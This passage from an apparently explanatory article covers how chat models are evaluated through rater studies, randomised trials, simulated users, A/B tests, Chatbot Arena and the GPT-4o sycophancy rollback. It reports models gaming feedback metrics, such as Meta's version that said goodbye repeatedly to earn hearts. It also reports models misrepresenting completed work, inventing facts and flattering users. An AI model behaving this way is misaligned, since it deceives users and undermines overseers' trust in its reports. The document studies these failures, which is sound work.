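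Even a small bias matters when two models are close in quality. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time, a model that is wordier than its predecessor but no better could win 540 comparisons out of 1,000. Developers can't just penalise length, because some questions need a long answer. Attempts to remove length bias from automated judges more than doubled the judges' failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

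Asking raters what they value doesn't solve the problem either. PRISM's participants rated helpfulness and factual accuracy most important, at about 89 out of 100 each. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of their scores and found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely associated with the scores as text measures of the qualities the survey had asked about. Those measures are crude, so the participants may have understood their own tastes better than this suggests, and people who valued a quality did tend to prefer models that other participants perceived as strong in it. Specific comments were more informative about length, since participants who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A developer should therefore ask what was wrong with an answer as well as which qualities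 matter in general.

### Which raters, and whether they did the work

An overall win rate can hide disagreement between groups. The 540 wins above could consist of 480 out of 800 from native speakers of English (60%) and 60 out of 200 from everyone else (30%). The new model would then be much worse for the second group, but a developer who looked only at the total would release it as an improvement.

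Google researchers built a dataset called DICES in 2023 to study such disagreements about safety. Many people of varied backgrounds rated the same chatbot conversations, and groups that differed in age, gender or ethnicity sometimes gave systematically different ratings. Taking a majority vote erases these differences, so a developer needs to record raters' demographics and recruit enough people from each group to compare them.

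Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's participants, who were born in 75 countries, also had stable differences in how much weight they gave to features such as length. But the median participant had six conversations, so the researchers could estimate each person's weights only poorly. Information about the individual improved their predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points.

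Some paid workers also get an AI to do the task for them. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of the crowdworkers they had hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. People have less reason to use one when they are choosing between two answers than when they are writing. But if AI judges favour flattery more than people do, even a minority of such workers could push a rating study towards the more sycophantic model. Researchers try to screen these workers out. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, excluded participants who failed attention checks or whom Prolific's software flagged as finishing "inhumanly quickly", but a worker who took their time copying a chatbot's answers could pass both checks.

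### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A rating collected after one conversation can't show how using a model every day affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to study this. They enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the study received $100 each.

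The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot with three kinds of conversation:

| | Any subject | A set personal topic each day | A set impersonal topic each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
| Neutral voice | Condition 4 | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |
| Engaging voice | Condition 7 | Condition 8 | Condition 9 |

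Weekly surveys measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot more each day. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended conversations.

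Adjusting for time makes the comparison harder to interpret. Participants with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day and those with text for 4.35, so the assigned condition affected how long they talked. Holding time constant removes part of the effect of using a voice and may make the groups less comparable.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the researchers did not assign people to long or short use. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but a participant whose life got worse during the month might have talked to the chatbot more as a result.

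Loneliness and time spent with other people also fell slightly overall. Because every participant used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the season and holidays had caused these changes.

More than 60% of those who enrolled do not appear in the results. If people who found the chatbot distressing were more likely to leave, the trial understates the harm. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, so the trial included few heavy users, who may be the people most at risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of more than 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest signs of emotion. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent (an invented figure),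 a random sample of 981 would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

### Newer trials

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether people's first impressions of a model last. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

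In the first session, participants rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Participants did not find the warmer versions more helpful, and their mental and social health did not benefit from using them. Yet they grew sadder about parting from the model as the month went on, and 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A developer who compared these versions after one conversation would have overestimated how much people would like the warmer ones a month later.

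Longer exposure doesn't always reduce a model's appeal, though. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, who either discussed personal problems with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot or were assigned no chatbot. Those assigned the affirming one felt more understood than users of the other two throughout the trial, and this feeling grew. They also rated their conversations as more helpful, but they ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Repeated ratings of the chatbot alone would not have revealed this difference, which the researchers found by asking about life outside the chat.

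That difference is small, and the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where uncritical support is most likely to do harm. The average effect in everyday use may be even smaller.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the design by taking AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 active ChatGPT users $40 a week and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

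This is closer to a comparison with no chatbot, and the participants had been using AI for their own purposes. But they knew they had given it up and may have expected to feel better. The researchers gave the other group one day without AI partly to reduce this problem. The result concerns AI assistants in general, so a developer can't use it to decide which version of a model to release.

An effect this small is easy to miss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, about four times the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

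### Simulated users

Participant payments alone cost about $98,000 in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Having a second language model play the user is much cheaper. *SimulatorArena* (2025) calls real users the gold standard but argues that simulated ones can be an effective, low-cost substitute.

The most direct test so far is less encouraging. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 paid people and 31 simulators play customers of an airline or a shop. Everyone dealt with the same AI agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too polite, too wordy and too cooperative, as the figures for one of them, GPT-4o, show:

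| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o playing the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might start by saying only that they need help with a return, while a simulator typically gives a full name, email address and order number, which makes the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. An agent that fails when customers are vague or impatient could therefore do well in simulation and still annoy many real customers.

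Simulators are also poor at rating conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task. A developer therefore can't correct its ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users realistic. In a small experiment with one model, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed. Some features improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In November 2026, *ToolTurns* still described simulated users as more cooperative and verbose than its reference dialogues. An automated judge nevertheless gave the simulated users a higher score for quality, 0.851 against 0.772, partly because its criteria favoured longer conversations. Such a judge could make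 an unrealistic simulator look realistic.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the models rank in the same order. That seems sensible for customer service, where a database records whether the agent changed the right booking. The approach is less useful for predicting how people will react, since a model that persuades other models may not persuade voters. Anthropic called the helpful-only Mythos 5.1's high score in the voter-suppression test inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

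### How paid participants differ from real users

Even the people in these studies are imperfect substitutes for users. Zhou and colleagues' participants played customers from written instructions and had no real flight to miss if the agent made a mistake. Real customers might be angrier or check the booking more carefully, so the simulators may differ from real users even more than these studies measured.

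Paid participants also discuss different topics than ordinary users do. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The OpenAI and MIT trial assigned personal topics to a third of its participants. It therefore provides far more evidence about such conversations than a random sample of users would, but its average effect is not the average effect on users.

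A conversation may also affect people differently when they are told to have it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a 28-day trial with the same three-by-three design. Participants given a daily prompt may mainly want to finish the task, unlike a user who turns to a chatbot after an argument because they want something from it.

Payment also hides one of the clearest signs of dissatisfaction, quitting, because participants who would lose money by leaving may continue with a model they dislike. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by letting participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. This choice measures attachment better than a survey answer does, though some participants may have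 said goodbye out of politeness.

Researchers can instead follow people who use a chatbot for their own reasons. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The study lasted far longer than any of the trials, but its participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people who were already becoming unhappy may have used it more.

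## A/B tests with real users

An A/B test avoids many of the problems with paid participants because the people in it already use the product for their own reasons. Users are randomly assigned to the new model or the old one, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. It is often much harder to tell whether the difference is good for users.

### How a test runs

The developer first chooses whether to randomise users, conversations or single messages. Most tests of chat models randomise users, so that each person keeps the same version throughout. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), which reports a test of an AI design tool, describes a common way to do this. A hash function, which always turns the same account ID into the same number, sorted users into 1,000 buckets. The old and new versions each got 100 buckets, or 10% of users. For the first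 four days each version had only 1%, which limits the damage if a new version is broken.

Randomly assigning conversations, rather than users, to each version gives the developer more units to compare, but one person can then use both versions. In the experiment described in *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024), Microsoft randomly assigned each support session to an old or new bot that helped developers with login problems. Someone the old bot had failed to help could start another session, already annoyed, and get the new one. Assigning single messages is riskier, because one version may have to continue a conversation that the other has handled badly.

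Next, the developer holds everything else fixed. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) shows why. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Without changing the model, Microsoft stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form, and users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions. In a chatbot, the system prompt or the safeguards could have a similar influence. Microsoft also tested a new model with and without changes to the editor. Users dismissed 12% more suggestions than the comparison group with the new model alone, but 10% fewer with the new model and the editor changes together. A developer who tested only the combination might have credited the model with the improvement.

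Counting the people in each group before looking at outcomes can reveal a faulty test. If a test assigns 100,000 users by a fair coin toss, each group should have 50,000, give or take a few hundred. A split of 50,800 to 49,200 is five standard errors from even, so something has probably gone wrong. For example, the new version may crash for some users before it records them, which would remove the people with the worst experience from the data. Microsoft checked for such mismatches in its Copilot tests and found none.

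The developer then compares the outcomes, and the calculation has to reflect whether users or individual prompts were randomly assigned. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to a baseline or to one of two versions that Meta had trained to attract more heart reactions. The milder version raised the share of messages with a heart by 9.7%, with a p-value of 0.034, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 3.4% of the time. But the calculation treated a million prompts in each group as independent, and one user can send many prompts. If each user sent ten, and the correlation between one person's reactions was only 0.02, the variance would be 18% larger and the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The more aggressive version's 28% rise is much more secure, since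 it would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large.

Microsoft avoided this problem by first averaging most of its Copilot metrics for each user. For the metric that counts characters of accepted code, it also capped each person's total at 35,000 so a few heavy users could not decide the result.

### What the metrics measure

| Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
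|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | How the few people who react felt about an answer | Silent users, and mistakes the user hasn't noticed |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers a user prefers on reading them | How much better it is, and what happens when the user relies on it |
| Return visits | Whether people keep using the product | Why they come back |
| Task completion | Whether the user apparently got something done | Mistakes that surface later, and conversations with no definite task |

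Users put hearts on about 0.1% of the messages in Han and colleagues' study, so the 28% rise amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, or about 21,000 more per million. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and the model had apparently learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned hearts. It sometimes did so repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score, from a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%. This version did best of the three on the A/B test's metric, and Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading its responses.

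Ratings also leave out users who quit in irritation. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes a conversational bot that a team entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for such bots. The team compared an opening of three small-talk dialogues with one of eight, counting only rated conversations, and found almost no difference. The comparison would exclude users who gave up during the longer opening without leaving a rating. There were probably few of them, since the team collected 906 rated conversations for the short opening and 883 for the long one.

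Side-by-side choices are useful because both models answer the same message, but in a long conversation the earlier answers can favour the model that wrote them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handled this when raters compared models for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each choice, the conversation continued from one of the two answers, picked at random regardless of which one the rater preferred.

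People's choices between single answers may still fail to predict how they use a model over a week. Before Meta deployed version 12 of its character model, a scoring model trained on people's choices scored it higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons drawn from users' conversations. In a seven-day A/B test, however, one measure of engagement rose by only 0.05% and another fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, the scoring model had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led version 12 to give answers that the scoring model could not judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% from this kind of scoring model as a warning sign.

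Meta's two measures of engagement can move in opposite directions. Breadth is the share of days in the test on which the average user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Suppose that with the old model 400 users send 20 messages each and another 100 send two each, an average of 16.4. If the new model drives away those 100 casual users and changes nothing else, depth rises 22%, to 20, although nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

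Companies like to measure return visits because they are closely tied to revenue. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot company Chai tested a method of discarding dull answers on groups of 10,000 new users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. That is a success for an entertainment product, but people also have long conversations with an assistant that keeps misunderstanding them, and users who have become dependent on a chatbot visit often. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also about Chai's chatbots, acknowledges that retention may not match what a developer wants to know, but it uses time spent instead, which has the same weakness.

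Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with return visits. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users, because enthusiastic people may both send more hearts and be more likely to come back.

For tasks with a clear end, a developer can try to measure success more directly. Microsoft counted how often users of its support bot escalated a question to a human. A low rate can mean that the bot solved the problem or that users gave up. Copilot uses a stricter measure, the number of characters of suggested code that a programmer accepts and has not removed after 30 seconds or five minutes. Code that causes a bug the next week still counts as a success, and longer suggestions can raise the total without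 being better. The design tool's developers counted follow-up messages asking it to fix or redo its work. A language model identified these messages, and nobody had checked its labels against human ones.

### Novelty, memory and repeated looks

People may like a new model at first because it is new, and their enthusiasm can fade, as it did for the warmer models in Kirk and colleagues' trial. *Blending Is All You Need* provides a way to separate a good start from lasting appeal. It approximates engagement on day $t$ as $\alpha t^{\gamma}$, where $\alpha$ is the starting level and $\gamma$, normally negative, sets how quickly interest fades. The ratio of the new model's engagement to the old one's is then

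$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{new}}}{\alpha_{\text{old}}}\; t^{\,\gamma_{\text{new}}-\gamma_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose the new model starts 20% higher, but its $\gamma$ is lower by 0.1 (both figures are invented). It is 12% ahead on day 2, loses its lead soon after day 6, and is 15% behind by day 30. A test of a day or two, like those Amodei described at Anthropic, would lead to the wrong choice. Most of Microsoft's Copilot tests ran for at least seven days and some for 14, which also evens out the difference between weekdays and weekends. But two weeks may be too short if users lose interest slowly.

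Another problem is that users remember earlier conversations, which can affect how they rate later ones. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018), about another Alexa Prize entry, reports that its researchers discarded scores from returning users, since someone who had enjoyed an earlier conversation might rate the next one generously. They also ran all versions at the same time, because the people who talk to Alexa vary with the hour and the season. Discarding returning users' scores reduces the bias from earlier conversations, but it also means the test can't show how people feel about the chatbot after a month.

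Many chatbots now keep notes about each user that carry over between conversations. If a test assigns model versions by conversation, each version will read notes that the other wrote. Assigning versions by user prevents this, but the new model still starts with all the old model's notes. The two groups may therefore be more alike at first than they will be later, and a short test could understate the difference. Testing only new users, as Chai did, avoids this problem, though they may want different things from regular users. Microsoft drew a fresh random sample of users for every Copilot test, so that effects left over from one experiment were spread evenly across the groups in the next.

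A test can also mislead if the developer keeps checking it. If the two models are identical, checking after each tenth of the data and stopping at the first significant difference raises the chance of a false alarm from the usual 5% to about 19%. Developers can avoid this by fixing the length of the test in advance or using a stricter threshold at each check. Microsoft stopped four of its 24 Copilot tests early, mostly because the interim results were clearly bad. This is easier to defend than stopping early for a good result, because a false alarm then leads the company to reject a promising model, not to release a bad one to all users.

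Checking many metrics raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking one metric many times does. Microsoft reported 12 metrics for its final model. If they were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% threshold. The simple Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of metrics, which gives 0.42% here. The 10% fall in dismissed suggestions had a p-value of 4.5%, which is above the corrected threshold, as Microsoft acknowledges. The editor also showed suggestions 11% faster with the new model, and the p-value for that result is well below the threshold.

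A result that isn't significant also doesn't show that nothing has changed. The amount of code that users kept for 30 seconds fell by 3.25%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 2.4%. The new model may well be harmless by this measure, but the test could not rule out a loss of nearly 9%.

### Harms that a test doesn't register

While developing an earlier Copilot model, staff noticed that it often wrote the right code one or a few lines away from where it belonged. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, neither the automated benchmarks nor the A/B tests had detected this. Most of the candidate models rejected in that period had similar faults, including duplicated code and overeager edits, which showed up when people tried the models. Microsoft then turned the worst cases into 19 checks for later versions.

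Misplaced code annoys users immediately, yet it didn't show up in the A/B test metrics. A dangerous answer that one user in a million receives is very unlikely to noticeably change an average. For rare and severe risks, OpenAI prefers traditional evaluations to its own method of rerunning ordinary conversations, because evaluations can test for the danger directly.

A/B tests also miss slow harms. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad financial advice may not lose money until long after the test has ended, and may never connect the loss to the advice. Dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop, and meanwhile it increases return visits, which the test may count as an improvement. User ratings can also miss harm to other people, since someone who gets help writing a convincing scam will probably give the response a thumbs up.

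To find such problems, the developer has to read conversations from the test, or have another model read them, rather than wait for a metric to change. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Two analyses of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wanted to know whether it was missing faults that appeared only in real use. It took a large sample of conversations from its website and app that users had rated or that automatic classifiers had flagged as potentially harmful. Claude Opus 4.5 judged how well Claude had behaved in each, and Anthropic grouped the problems into seven types:

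- giving in, over a long conversation, to a request that the model would have refused at the start
- dropping an opinion as soon as the user contradicts it
- inventing facts or citations
- unprovoked hostility towards the user
- wrong statements about what Claude or its apps can do
- misrepresenting completed work, for example by not mentioning that part of a program is only a mock-up
- exaggerated praise for the user's work.

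In the first analysis, Anthropic estimated how common each type of fault was in conversations from a comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the week of 26 January 2026. It again used only conversations that users had rated or classifiers had flagged. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, looked for faults, and Opus 4.5 had to confirm each one. Opus 4.6 gave in to gradual persuasion less often than Opus 4.5 but misrepresented completed work more often.

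The second analysis started from recent conversations in which two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had shown one of the faults. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each respond five times from the same point and counted how often the fault recurred. Opus 4.6 misrepresented completed work less often than Opus 4.5 and invented fewer facts, but it was no better at resisting gradual persuasion. The second analysis did not reproduce either of the differences that had stood out in the first.

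Anthropic notes some limits of the method but doesn't settle which analysis is right. One possible explanation lies in how conversations got into the first. Suppose that both models misrepresent their work in 1% of conversations, and that users rate a tenth of those. Suppose also that users or classifiers pick out 2% of Opus 4.5's other conversations but only 1% of Opus 4.6's, because the newer model has fewer other problems. In 100,000 conversations with each model (all these figures are invented), the sample would contain:

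| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with misrepresented work | 100 | 100 |
| Other rated or flagged conversations | 1,980 | 990 |
| Share with misrepresented work | 4.8% | 9.2% |

Opus 4.6 appears almost twice as bad, though the two models are equally honest about their work. Reducing one fault can make every other fault look more common, because they all share a denominator. The fall in gradual persuasion is consistent with this, since classifiers would have had fewer harmful conversations to flag. Anthropic's 95% confidence intervals cover only chance variation in sampling, so they don't rule out a difference in what users and classifiers select.

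The reruns also have a selection problem. They begin where Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 went wrong, so they test whether the newer models repeat old mistakes. If Opus 4.6 overstates what it has done in new situations, perhaps because people give it longer tasks, the reruns won't include those situations.

Changes in tool use could also have biased the result. When a model stopped to ask a question or use a tool earlier than the original had, there was often no final answer to judge, and Anthropic scored the attempt as not applicable. Suppose Opus 4.5 answers directly in all of 100 attempts and misrepresents its work in 30. Opus 4.6 stops to use a tool in 40 of its 100 attempts, leaving no answer to score, and misrepresents its work in 12 of the other 60. The measured rates are 30% and 20%, but if Opus 4.6 would have gone on to misrepresent its work in 18 of the 40 missing attempts, the true rate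 is 30% for both models. The missing attempts may even be the most informative, since a model that uses tools has more work to misrepresent. The bias could equally make Opus 4.6 look worse if it was using the tools to check its work.

Both results may also be correct, because they measure different things. Opus 4.6 could be more honest than Opus 4.5 in the same situation and still misrepresent its work more often overall, if it gets into such situations more often. Neither figure shows how common the fault is in ordinary use. To measure that, Anthropic would need a random sample of all the conversations in the comparison, rated or not. It could also start the reruns from ordinary conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, and let each attempt continue until the model finished the task.

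Anthropic was also unsure of its automatic judges, which it had not fully validated for some types of fault. It reported moderate differences between the models and no significant unexpected concerns. That seems a fair summary, though it leaves open whether users should trust a message that a job is done more or less when it comes from Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor.

### Public comparison sites and Llama 4

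Chatbot Arena, run by the organisation LMArena, resembles an A/B test open to the public. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. On its scale, a model that scores $d$ points more than another should beat it with probability

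$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 38 points therefore means winning about 55% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. Unlike users in an ordinary A/B test, visitors know they are judging models and may write prompts they don't need answered. They also vote on what they have just read, so the site shares the weaknesses of other side-by-side comparisons.

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the tested version, though many people had assumed they were the same model.

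LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It changed its policies, added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 comparisons. These showed that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked below several older models. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. The votes were genuine, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about the public version.

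Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the site's image leaderboard. A company could test many variants, release only the one with the best score, and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the site.

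Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. Suppose each has a true score of 1200, and the limited number of votes gives each measured score a standard error of 10 points. One variant will score 1200 on average. With two, the typical gap between their scores is $10\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 11.3$ points, and the better one is half of that above the middle, at about 1205.6. More variants push the expected maximum higher:

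| Identical variants tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

A company with 27 tries thus gains about 20 points over a competitor with one try, from luck alone. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions that differed scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

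LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect and the charge of unfairness. It argues that the paper's simulated gain of 100 points depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. This objection has some merit, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In the calculation above, 50 variants would produce that gain if the standard error were about five points instead of ten. LMArena also points out that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was noise. That is true, but a company that can choose its best score benefits from such noise.

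LMArena's better argument is that votes keep arriving after release. These new votes played no part in choosing the winner, so if it collects as many after release as before, its expected inflation halves, and keeps shrinking as more arrive. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and could still gain 15 points in the example. Press coverage at launch would also come before most of the fresh votes.

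Singh and colleagues also say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants, while LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. LMArena adds that testing helps companies find their best model, which is a benefit when the variants differ, as Cohere's second pair probably did. But companies can get the same benefit if the site publishes every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend. In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it published scores only for publicly released models. Willison was disappointed that LMArena did not address the scores that companies could leave unpublished.

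Picking the best of several candidates can also inflate the results of developers' own A/B tests. Microsoft tried ten candidates in the last phase of its Copilot work and kept the one that did best overall, so the measured gains are probably a little too large. Testing the winner again on new users would give an unbiased estimate.

### Consent and exposure

Visitors to Chatbot Arena know that they are testing models, but users in a company's A/B test often don't. For example, people noticed Claude improving before Anthropic launched the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has also tested a change to what subscribers get. According to heise online's *Anthropic is temporarily removing Claude Code from the Pro tariff*, customers saw that Claude Code had disappeared from the description of the Pro subscription, and an Anthropic manager then explained that this was a test on 2% of new sign-ups.

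Companies have some good reasons not to ask users for consent before each test. They often change their models without anyone's specific consent, and a test on 1% of users exposes fewer people to a bad change than a full release does. Telling people about a test can also alter what they report. Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal test of its final Copilot model. All of them knew they were in an experiment. Of the 25 who replied, 22 noticed no difference and three thought the suggestions had improved. Those three may have been looking for an improvement, and people with nothing to report may not have answered.

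These reasons are weaker when the developer already suspects that one version is worse. Before giving their two heart-seeking models to users in the A/B test, Han and colleagues knew from automated scores that both were less helpful and less safe than the baseline. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more vulnerable than when they ask for a recipe. A company could announce such experiments in general terms, let people opt out, and keep its riskier versions out of personal conversations.

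Opt-in testing deals with the problem more fully. For its analysis of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used conversations that users had agreed to share. Users who agree to share data haven't necessarily agreed to try an unreleased model, but a developer could ask for both. If the developer then assigns volunteers to models at random, the comparison is valid for the volunteers but may not apply to other users.

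For example, suppose the old model makes a certain mistake in 2% of all conversations, while the new one makes it in 1% of conversations about programming and 3% of the rest. If 90% of the volunteers' conversations are about programming, the new model's rate among them is 1.2%, a clear improvement. But if only 40% of all users' conversations are, its overall rate is 2.2%, slightly worse than before.

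The developer can correct for this by weighting each topic by how common it is among all users, if it knows those frequencies and has enough volunteers for each topic. People who discuss an illness or a failing marriage with a chatbot may be the least willing to share the conversation, and those who do share may have milder problems than those who don't. Weighting by topic won't correct for that difference in severity unless the developer also measures it.

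## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the methods disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it, but some of the company's expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

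### How OpenAI reviewed the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and reviewed the result.

| Review stage | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
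| Safety evaluations | Mostly harmful requests from malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Good enough for the model to go on to an A/B test |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's rules | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

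A bad result in OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

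### How the training went wrong

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

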